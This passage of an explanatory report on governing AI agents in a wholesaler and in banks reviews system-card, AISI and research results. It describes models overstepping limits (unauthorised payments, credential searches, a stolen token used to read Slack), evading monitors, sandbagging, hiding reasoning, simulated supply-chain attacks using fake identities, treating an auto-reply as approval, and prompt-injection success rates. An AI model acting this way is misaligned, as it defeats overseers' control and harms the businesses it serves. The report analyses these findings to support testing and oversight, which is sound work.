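A permanent installation is hard to justify as insurance for a small company. Suppose a suitable server costs £40,000 a year and an engineer's time another £15,000. If a suspension happens once every five years and costs £24,000 each time, the expected loss is £4,800 a year, less than a tenth of the £55,000 spent to avoid it. A company that loses £100,000 a day and has no other fallback would lose £1.8 million in an 18-day suspension, or an average of £360,000 a year at the same frequency. The installation would be worth buying for that company even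 if the open-weight model could handle only a quarter of the work.

The wholesaler could instead keep a copy of an open-weight model, rent a server for two days each quarter to test it on old invoices, and rent one for longer during a suspension. It would still depend on a supplier, but many companies rent out servers, and the wholesaler could take its copy to any of them. If the tests cost £3,000 a year and the arrangement cut the cost of a suspension from £24,000 to £6,000, the expected saving would be £3,600 a year. That is only £600 more than the tests cost, so the wholesaler might reasonably settle for a second hosted model and two clerks who can still process invoices by hand.

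## Judging a more capable model before adopting it: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it its most capable widely available model to date. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent runs on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and the wholesaler's software vendor offers to move it to Astra. The wholesaler can take a few weeks to decide, unlike customers of Claude Fable 5, who had to change models overnight. In that time, it can read what OpenAI and outside testers have published and try Astra on its own invoices.

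### Reading the system card

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points about the release. Five describe better behaviour or new safeguards. The other two are warnings that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level of hacking ability and that its misbehaviour is harder to detect than Sol's.

For the wholesaler, the most useful part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a test in simulated workplace software, such as email and sales tools. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe way to finish. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often runs ended badly.

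| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

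For payments, adding the policy to Sol reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as switching to Astra without it. A salesman might quote the drop from 38.0% to 6.8%, which compares the two models without the policy. If the wholesaler's agent already has such a policy, the upgrade only reduces the rate from 7.4% to 4.3%. The policy is the default for OpenAI's users, but a vendor may have written its own instructions, so the wholesaler should ask which its agent uses. OpenAI deliberately chose hard tasks, so the comparison between the models is more informative than the rates themselves, and 4.3% does not predict how many of the wholesaler's payments would go wrong.

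The card also covers prompt injection, the term for attacks like the hidden text in the fraudster's invoice. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, let attackers try each scenario 15 times. At least one attempt succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27.0% with Sol. The wholesaler should give more weight to Gray Swan's result, because a fraudster can send more than one invoice. However, Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the 8.5% reflects the model and its safeguards together.

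To see how Astra would behave in real work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra and Sol each do the next step in a simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% if the flags are independent. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, and the PocketOS deletion began with such a search. In one case, when asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

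OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour by reading the models' written reasoning. Astra puts less incriminating material there, so some of the fall in flags may be due to misbehaviour the monitor missed. Tests of the models' actions are less open to this doubt. When a task ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes cases without the usual outside controls, but an agent that looks for a way round barriers in about one run in five still needs a gate in the payment system.

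OpenAI revised the card after publishing it. On 9 September, it added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. OpenAI also says that the card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so the "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the tables may differ from the one the wholesaler runs. The committee should record which edition of the card it read.

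### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI measured how well its models could control their written reasoning by asking them, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters. In passages of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to hide something in it. Astra's reasoning is also shorter than Sol's and more often nearly empty.

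When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a system and conceal it, the model sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert in OpenAI's own monitoring. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. In a passage quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra did so covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade detection, which no honest customer would do. A monitor designed to catch as much as possible caught nearly all the sabotage when given both the model's reasoning and its actions. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

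This affects how the wholesaler investigates mistakes. After the £38,000 payment, the agent's working notes were the best evidence that it had overstepped rather than simply mixed up two suppliers. With Astra those notes might be blank, so the wholesaler would have to rely on its log of what the agent opened, changed and sent. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by customers' Astra agents, and the wholesaler should ask its vendor whether anyone would pass on an alert from that monitoring.

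OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considers a model's alignment the main protection and monitoring an extra layer. But some of the evidence that alignment improved comes from the same kind of monitoring that became less reliable. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that several of OpenAI's claims about what Astra cannot do are unjustified, including the claim that it cannot hide reasoning inside ordinary text. The workplace results are still good evidence that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in ordinary tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would conceal a problem.

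### The Critical rating and the British simulation

Critical means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra turned them into working attacks far more often than Sol did, and found and exploited two unknown flaws during the test.

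The rating measures ability, and the customer's version has safeguards against using that ability, so the rating belongs mainly under impact in the risk register. A check built into the payment system will stop an agent as long as the agent cannot break that system. Companies used to be able to safely assume that an invoice agent couldn't. With Astra, the safety of that assumption depends on the safeguards and on how few other systems the agent can reach.

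The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how Astra uses this ability when a task goes badly. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. The institute counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented people to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

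These rates don't apply to the product on sale. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and an invoice agent wouldn't be given a hacking exercise. Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation, and may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. AISI still thinks similar behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

The ranking is harder to dismiss because it reverses OpenAI's. Skill may explain part of the difference, since a model that cannot finish a supply-chain attack scores zero however willing it is. But Astra also attempted more of the intermediate steps, such as creating false identities. One model can evidently keep to its limits better than another in office work and worse in a hacking exercise, so a buyer should look for tests that resemble the work it plans to give the model.

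How often Astra attacked depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. OpenAI reports that it attacked in 60 of 499 institute runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The 12% is well below the 29.2% the institute published, so anyone who quotes either figure should give its source.

Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of a set of runs, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the agent emails the wholesaler's clerk to ask whether it may change a supplier's bank details, her out-of-office reply should not be able to count as approval.

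On the day AISI published its results, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the behaviour AISI had found. The decision suggests that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It also shows that a company cannot assume a new version will behave better than the last, even within one model family.

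### Whether instructions matter more than the model

None of these tests used the wholesaler's own instructions. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) argues that for small firms the instructions matter far more than the choice of model.

The study simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who came in two days a month, and 415 contacts. An agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were classed as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 contacts met all three conditions. In some runs, the agent's standing instructions included these conditions, and in others they covered only its role in client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly unhappy messages about the low number of recipients but never told the agent to break a rule.

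The model was deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the conditions written down and in 13 of 15 without them. (The abstract compares 13 with 2, but the manager sent only three messages in the runs that produced the 2.) If writing down the conditions made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about once in 400 such experiments. The size of the effect is less certain, as the 95% ranges for the failure rates are 8% to 55% with the conditions and 60% to 98% without.

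In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. By the paper's count, 131 of them, or 60%, had given no demonstrable consent. Voroshilov puts the share at 94% and writes that emailing people without such consent is an offence in Hong Kong that carries up to three years in prison. The higher figure fits the share of recipients who were outside the authorised audience for any reason.

In all 30 runs, the agent searched for contacts who did not qualify, but in 13 it then emailed none of them. A log of searches would therefore have given earlier warning than the sent messages. Reading the messages would not have helped much, because each was correct except that it went to the wrong person. Even in ten runs without pressure, between one and five recipients per run were ineligible, because duplicate records contradicted each other.

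Voroshilov then added four controls: a statement of purpose repeated at every step, a search tool limited to eligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. With all four, the agent emailed no ineligible people in 15 runs. With only the log and the check, it tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. In two of those runs the agent emailed nobody, so a control that only blocks actions can also stop legitimate work.

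The paper is a demonstration in one fictional firm with one task. Its author wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone and sells advice on AI governance. The larger problem is that the subtitle says deployment practice and "not model capability" determines compliance, when the only other model tested was GPT-4o. GPT-4o ran only the vague version, twice, and hit a 40-step limit both times, in one run after emailing 28 ineligible people. The study gives good evidence that written limits help, but it hardly tests whether a better model would help too.

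OpenAI's workplace test varied both the model and its instructions. Across all outcomes, changing the model cut the rate from 18.8% to 3.4%, while adding the confirmation policy to the old model cut it to 8.0%. OpenAI is selling a newer model and Voroshilov is selling advice, but OpenAI's figures are the better guide to this question because they compare several models on the same tasks. They also suggest that good instructions matter most with a weaker model. The wholesaler can rewrite its instructions this week at almost no expense, so it should do that first and then measure what Astra adds.

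### Testing the agent on the company's own work

A bank would give this work to its model validators, but the wholesaler has only a clerk, someone from IT and its vendor. They can start by listing harms specific to the business. The agent might pay into a changed account without a clerk's code, pay an invoice twice, reveal one supplier's prices to another, or drop an invoice it cannot match without reporting it. For each harm, they need a check that a program can make afterwards, such as comparing the ledger before and after the run.

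The agent should work in a copy of the ledger and payment system, with no real money but with exactly the permissions it will have in use. If the test account has fewer permissions, testers will miss the important ways the agent could overstep its authority. The tasks should include obstacles, such as a missing attachment or an absent clerk.

Faults in the copy can also make test results misleading. In early versions of Voroshilov's simulation, a misspelt field name made the search tool return the whole database, and the agent treated the results as a filtered list. Voroshilov had to throw out 51 pilot runs because of faults in the simulation. The wholesaler can guard against this by manually making a forbidden payment in the copy and seeing whether its checks catch it.

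Next, people should try to make the agent break its rules, which is called red-teaming. A security specialist will think of testing it with hidden text in an invoice, while a clerk who has dealt with suppliers for years may think of a director who phones at five o'clock and wants everything paid that day.

Staff turn every failure into a regression test and rerun it on each new version. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026), a preprint on agent testing, warns against adjusting an agent on the same cases used to judge it, because the score then shows only that the agent has learned those cases. The wholesaler should set aside a third of its cases and use them only for the final decision.

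They also point out that "succeeds within three attempts" is a very different standard from "succeeds three times in a row". One agent scored 97% by the first standard and 34% by the second. An agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts would get both scores, since 1 − 0.3³ is about 97% and 0.7³ is about 34%. When a vendor quotes a success rate, the wholesaler should ask how many attempts the test allowed, because an invoice agent usually gets only one.

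If a language model grades the runs, staff need to grade some too and compare the results. Wattamwar and colleagues recommend at least 100 examples graded by people and a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 or more. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce: κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If 5 runs in 100 are bad and the automated grader passes everything, it agrees with the staff 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. The 0.6 threshold is a rule of thumb, and a grader that meets it could still miss most of the rare failures, so staff should also count how many of the bad runs it caught.

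After these tests, the wholesaler can run Astra alongside Sol for two weeks, with Astra proposing payments but not making them. It can then let Astra pay invoices under £500 from long-standing suppliers, and later all other invoices. The wholesaler should keep Sol ready to take over during this rollout.

### How much a clean test proves

If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 1%, the agent would fail on about 100 of every 10,000 invoices. For Voroshilov's 15 clean runs with all four controls, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 18%.

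Comparing two versions takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, the wholesaler needs this many runs of each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

With only 300 runs of each version, the worse one would show no more failures than the better one about a fifth of the time. At Astra's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 2,300 runs would cost about $690 if the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in each. The staff time to prepare the invoices and check doubtful results would probably cost more. AISI's free tool, optstop, keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough.

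A small company can save most of this effort by testing the difficult cases. Suppose one invoice in 50 presents an obstacle, and the agent oversteps only then. The wholesaler would need about 3,000 clean runs on the usual mix of invoices to show that the overall rate is below 0.1%. With only invoices that present obstacles, 60 clean runs would show that the rate on those is below 5%, which puts the overall rate below a fiftieth of that, or 0.1%. This works only if the obstacles are varied, because 60 runs with the same missing attachment would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when a clerk is absent.

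The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. If Astra recognised half of the wholesaler's 300 tests and behaved well in all of those, only the other 150 runs would be informative, and the limit would double to 2%.

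More realistic tests reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases. After excluding every task where either model showed such suspicion, OpenAI still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. Excluding these tasks helps, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The wholesaler can make its own tests more realistic by using last year's invoices with their original file names and not calling the test account "test". The limited rollout is still the best check because it uses live invoices.

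### The case for a less capable model

Routine work such as matching invoices to orders does not require a model that can discover unknown flaws in a web browser. A less capable model usually costs less and can do less damage if it oversteps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published with a later release in November, reports that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. For routine work, most companies could reasonably start with the cheapest model that passes their tests and require each department to justify using a stronger one.

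In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Terra, a sister model that scored a little below Sol on a test of clinical work, made unauthorised transactions in 4.6% of runs with the confirmation policy, close to Astra's 4.3%. It also sent data to the wrong place about as rarely as Astra. But it sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 6.6% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Astra. Terra might suit an agent that only handles payments, but Astra would be the better choice for one that also writes to suppliers.

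A less capable model isn't always safer. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cyber tests, and in OpenAI's tests it resisted hidden instructions less well than Astra. A lower price doesn't guarantee a lower risk rating either. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models reached the Critical cyber level. Familiarity is therefore not a good reason for the wholesaler to keep Sol. It should run the same tests on Terra as on Astra and adopt Terra if it passes.

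### Pinned versions, retirements and renewed approval

Test results apply only to the version of the model the wholesaler tested. Pinning keeps the agent on that version, but only if the vendor's contract names a dated version and not just a product. Even then, the provider may change the safety filters around the model, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5. A pinned model also falls behind newer ones, so pinning is most useful for choosing when to upgrade.

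A scheduled retirement limits that choice. If the wholesaler needs four weeks to test a successor, up to four more until its committee meets, and six for the staged rollout, the switch could take 14 weeks. That is slightly longer than a 90-day notice period, even if nothing goes wrong. The wholesaler should therefore begin testing when a successor goes on sale, without waiting for the retirement notice. It should also ask the vendor for advance notice of every model change and a period when both versions are available.

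The committee's approval should list the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and the committee should review the approval again if any of them changes. A new kind of document can matter as much as a new model, because an agent that has only read invoices may handle a court order badly. Small changes need only the regression tests and the 60 runs with obstacles, but a new model or wider permissions justify the full procedure.

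Outside events can also make an approval out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. In results published in December, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical run cost $168. The original GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, at a typical cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

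Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many reasons to be cautious about the results. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

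If the wholesaler had approved Astra in October, it would now have to rescore two register entries. In the cyber-attack entry, the likelihood rises, as it did for the bank after Mythos Preview. In the entry for the wholesaler's own agent, the new result mainly affects the impact score, because it shows how far Astra could get from one foothold inside a network if its safeguards failed. Restricting the agent's network connections was already sensible after the July attack and is now more urgent.

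## Bank supervisors leave generative AI out of their model guidance: SR 26-2, April 2026

Banks were testing and approving statistical models long before language models existed. They use them to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look fraudulent. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance on how they expected banks to manage the risks of these models. On 17 April 2026, ten days after the Treasury meeting about Claude Mythos Preview, the supervisors replaced it with a version that leaves out agents and generative AI (models that produce text, code or images).

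The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance together. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is numbered SR 26-2 and replaces a 2011 letter, SR 11-7.

### Managing the risk of a credit score

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes what a careful bank would do with a model its staff have built, such as one that estimates the chance that a loan applicant will default within a year.

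The bank first enters the model in an inventory, with its purpose, owner, data and current version. It then ranks the model by materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose. A model used to decide on $2 billion of loans ranks far above one used to forecast queues in branches. The bank may do little more than list the lowest-ranked models and watch for changes.

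The bank then has the model validated, preferably by people who did not build it. They check whether its design and data make sense. For example, if the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment, the model may underestimate defaults in a recession. The validators also compare predictions with results. Suppose the model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank expected 200 defaults, but 260 borrowers defaulted. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 14. The excess of 60 is more than four times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But defaults are not independent when a large local employer closes, so the validators would look for a cause like that before blaming the model.

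The guidance calls this kind of criticism "effective challenge". It requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. A validator who finds the 60 extra defaults but cannot make the lending department act on them has not provided effective challenge.

After approval, staff keep comparing the model's predictions with actual results. If the developers add a new input, such as rent payments, the validators review the model again. If the lending department wants to use the score for small businesses, the bank should analyse that use separately, because a sound model can still cause harm when used for a purpose it was not designed for.

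### What changed after 15 years

The sequence above is broadly the same as in the 2011 guidance, but the new guidance gives much less detail on how to carry it out. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with assets of $1 billion or more | Banks with assets over $30 billion |
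| What counts as a model | Methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no longer those that are merely mathematical; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are out |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
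| Board and audit | Detailed duties, a yearly policy review and a list of audit tasks | Clear roles; auditors judge whether the practices are rigorous and effective |
| Vendor models | Covered | Covered in a separate section |

The new guidance also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that suffers heavy losses from a faulty credit score could therefore still face action, but the agencies would have to base it on the unsafe or unsound practice rather than on the bank's departure from the guidance.

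SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but banks treated it as more than that. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says SR 11-7 carried the full force of a supervisory expectation. It cites a Government Accountability Office finding that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That Act determines what agencies must submit to Congress, so the finding alone does not show that banks had to comply. Orrick gives better evidence of the guidance's practical effect, reporting that banks invested heavily in validation cycles and documentation to follow it, and that industry feedback suggested supervisors applied it more rigidly than intended, especially to community banks.

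### The exclusion and the promised questions

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and gives no other reason. Banks should use their existing risk management and governance to choose controls for these tools. The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that flags suspicious card payments.

The exclusion depends on the type of model, not on how the bank uses it. The guidance applies to a statistical model that scores applicants but not to a language model that judges the same applicants. A bank with $10 billion in assets that buys an AI agent will usually be outside the guidance because of both its size and the technology.

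In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" about model risk in general and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. It is unclear whether they have issued it. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' computer systems. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC asks, among other things, how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a new technology from a well-controlled experiment.

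By June, examiners were asking banks about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including the one for model risk. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October examiners were asking whether banks could audit an agent's decisions, keep it within its authority and shut it down. Banks therefore had to be ready to discuss agents with their examiners, even though the written guidance did not cover them.

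### Whether the agencies were right to wait

A framework designed for statistical models fits language models badly. The American Banker piece criticises the new guidance but accepts this, and says that rigidly applying the old framework was slowing careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change because it left room for innovation. Detailed rules could also have become outdated quickly, since three months later AI agents broke into Hugging Face in a way that few rule-writers would have foreseen.

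New rules may also be less necessary than they seem. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices, and laws on lending and consumer protection apply whatever software a bank uses.

The American Banker piece replies that the agencies removed an ill-fitting framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents, and each bank has to guess what counts as a good answer. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that some state attorneys general want Congress to take firmer action, the opposite of the federal agencies' approach. Elizabeth Warren has also asked the agencies to drop recent limits on examiners' criticism, according to Law360's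 *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The speed of change is a good reason to leave out technical detail, such as how to test a particular kind of model, but a weaker reason to leave out everything. In April the agencies could have asked banks for three things that don't depend on which model is newest: a list of their agents, a named owner for each and a way to switch them off. They could have left the rest for later.

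### The OCC's partial answer

On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap on its own by announcing a framework for examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, and the framework covers both ordinary AI systems and any more capable ones that follow. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specific to AI in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

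The OCC (2026) lists 16 areas an examiner may look at, from permitted uses to internal audit, and expects to revise the list regularly. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not need to define a separate risk appetite for it. Most of the document describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank would still be wise to read it, because it shows what an examiner may ask.

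State supervisors had published their own examination questions and risk tiers in September. Pape (2026) notes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, which makes many smaller lenders more likely to be asked those questions than the OCC's.

### The same steps with a purchased agent

Suppose the bank now buys a general-purpose agent for its loan department from a software vendor, and the agent runs on another company's model. The agent will ask applicants for missing documents, answer their questions, draft assessments and update records.

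The first difficulty is the inventory. The credit score's entry can state its use in one line, but staff can ask the agent to do anything its tools allow, so a list of its uses would soon be out of date. The bank can instead list what the agent may read, change and send. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds items from the OCC's framework, such as what the agent is not designed to do, who may use it and when to suspend it. The bank should also check what permissions allow when combined, because an agent that can read bank statements and send emails can disclose a statement, even if nobody listed that as a use.

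Permissions also matter more than sophistication when the bank ranks the agent. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework's four illustrative tiers are based on seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and the system's origin. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* points out that the framework has no compulsory formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier. If the loan agent gains the power to release funds, it may move up a tier even though the model hasn't changed.

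Validators then have to judge a model whose workings they can't see. They already face some of this problem with other vendor models, and under the April guidance the usual principles apply even when a vendor withholds code, data and methods. But with a purchased credit score, validators at least know what information goes in and what the number means. They know little about what a general-purpose model learned or from what data. They have to rely on the provider's system card, which describes the model's general behaviour but doesn't cover the bank's lending policy.

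Most of the evidence must therefore come from results, which are also harder to judge. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but a draft assessment can omit an important fact without anybody noticing, so somebody has to check a sample by hand. The agent may also answer the same question differently on different days. If it misquotes a fee in one attempt out of ten, a single test will miss the fault 90% of the time.

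Much of the 2011 guidance concerned the independence of validators, which is easy to achieve with a bought AI model because nobody at the bank built it. The problem is that validators have less influence over its developer. They can make the lending department rebuild a credit score, but they cannot make an AI provider retrain its model. They can change the agent's instructions, cut its access or reject it, and the bank should establish before buying the agent that they have the authority to do this.

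Monitoring has to check more than whether the software is running. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* notes that an agent can take harmful actions while working normally in a technical sense. It mentions rate limits and circuit breakers (automatic stops) as safeguards. If the loan agent is limited to changing 50 records an hour and staff notice a fault within two hours, they have at most 100 records to correct.

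Finally, the vendor or provider usually decides when an agent changes, whereas the bank controls changes to its own credit score. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a law firm's warning that vendors can switch models or add agents under contracts written before either was possible. Suppose the model changes every 13 weeks and validation takes six weeks. If the bank has to move to each new version immediately, it will spend nearly half the year running a version it has not finished validating. The April guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits and closer monitoring, but presents this as an exception for cases such as an urgent business need.

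Advance notice of changes would help the bank, as it would the wholesaler. The agencies are also rewriting their guidance on suppliers, with comments due by 16 November 2026. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the proposal would let banks match their checks to each supplier's risk and accept some residual risk where they have few alternatives. A bank that needs one of the few leading models may be in that position.

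### Agents that depend on other agents

Validating each agent separately can make the whole system look more reliable than it is. Suppose one agent extracts an applicant's income, a second assesses the loan and a third writes to the customer. If each is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent and none corrects another's mistake, then the system is right 0.98³ ≈ 94% of the time. Under the April guidance, banks should consider how their models depend on each other. That advice is just as useful for agents, even though the guidance doesn't cover them.

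The bank can at least test a chain it owns. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation controls all of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The bank has less control with each tier. If a customer's own agent writes to the loan agent, the bank can limit what its agent does in reply, but it cannot inspect or validate the customer's agent.

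### Whether an agent can earn authority

A bank could start a new agent on small, supervised tasks and give it more authority as its record grows. The wholesaler's staged rollout of Astra takes this approach, but the record justifies less authority than it may seem to.

Suppose the agent decides on fee refunds, and the bank will accept an expected loss of at most $1 per decision. Under the rule from the wholesaler's tests, the error rate is at most about 3/*n* after *n* decisions without an error. If an error costs at most the refund limit *L*, the expected loss per decision is at most about 3*L*/*n*, so the bank can raise the refund limit to *n*/3 dollars. That is $100 after 300 decisions without an error, and $1,000 after 3,000.

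At 100 decisions a week, the agent would reach 3,000 decisions in 30 weeks. But if the provider replaces the model every 13 weeks and the count restarts each time, the agent would never get past 1,300 clean decisions, which would give it a limit of about $430. The bank could carry over part of the record if the old and new versions behave alike in its tests, but it would have to judge how much, and a busy department would be tempted to carry over all of it.

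Copies of an agent can also make the same mistake in every branch on the same morning, whereas a human apprentice makes one mistake at a time. A record of easy refunds is weak evidence about handling a difficult one, as with the wholesaler's pilot in a quiet month.

The deeper objection is that an agent cannot be held responsible for what it does. An apprentice knows that ignoring the rules can mean losing a job, a licence or a reputation. Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" and "negotiating" for agents, but caution that these do not imply human-like intent or moral agency. The bank can limit further damage by taking authority away from an agent after a mistake, but this does not hold anybody responsible. When the bank raises the agent's limit, a person has to approve the increase and answer for it.

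### Who has to answer for an agent

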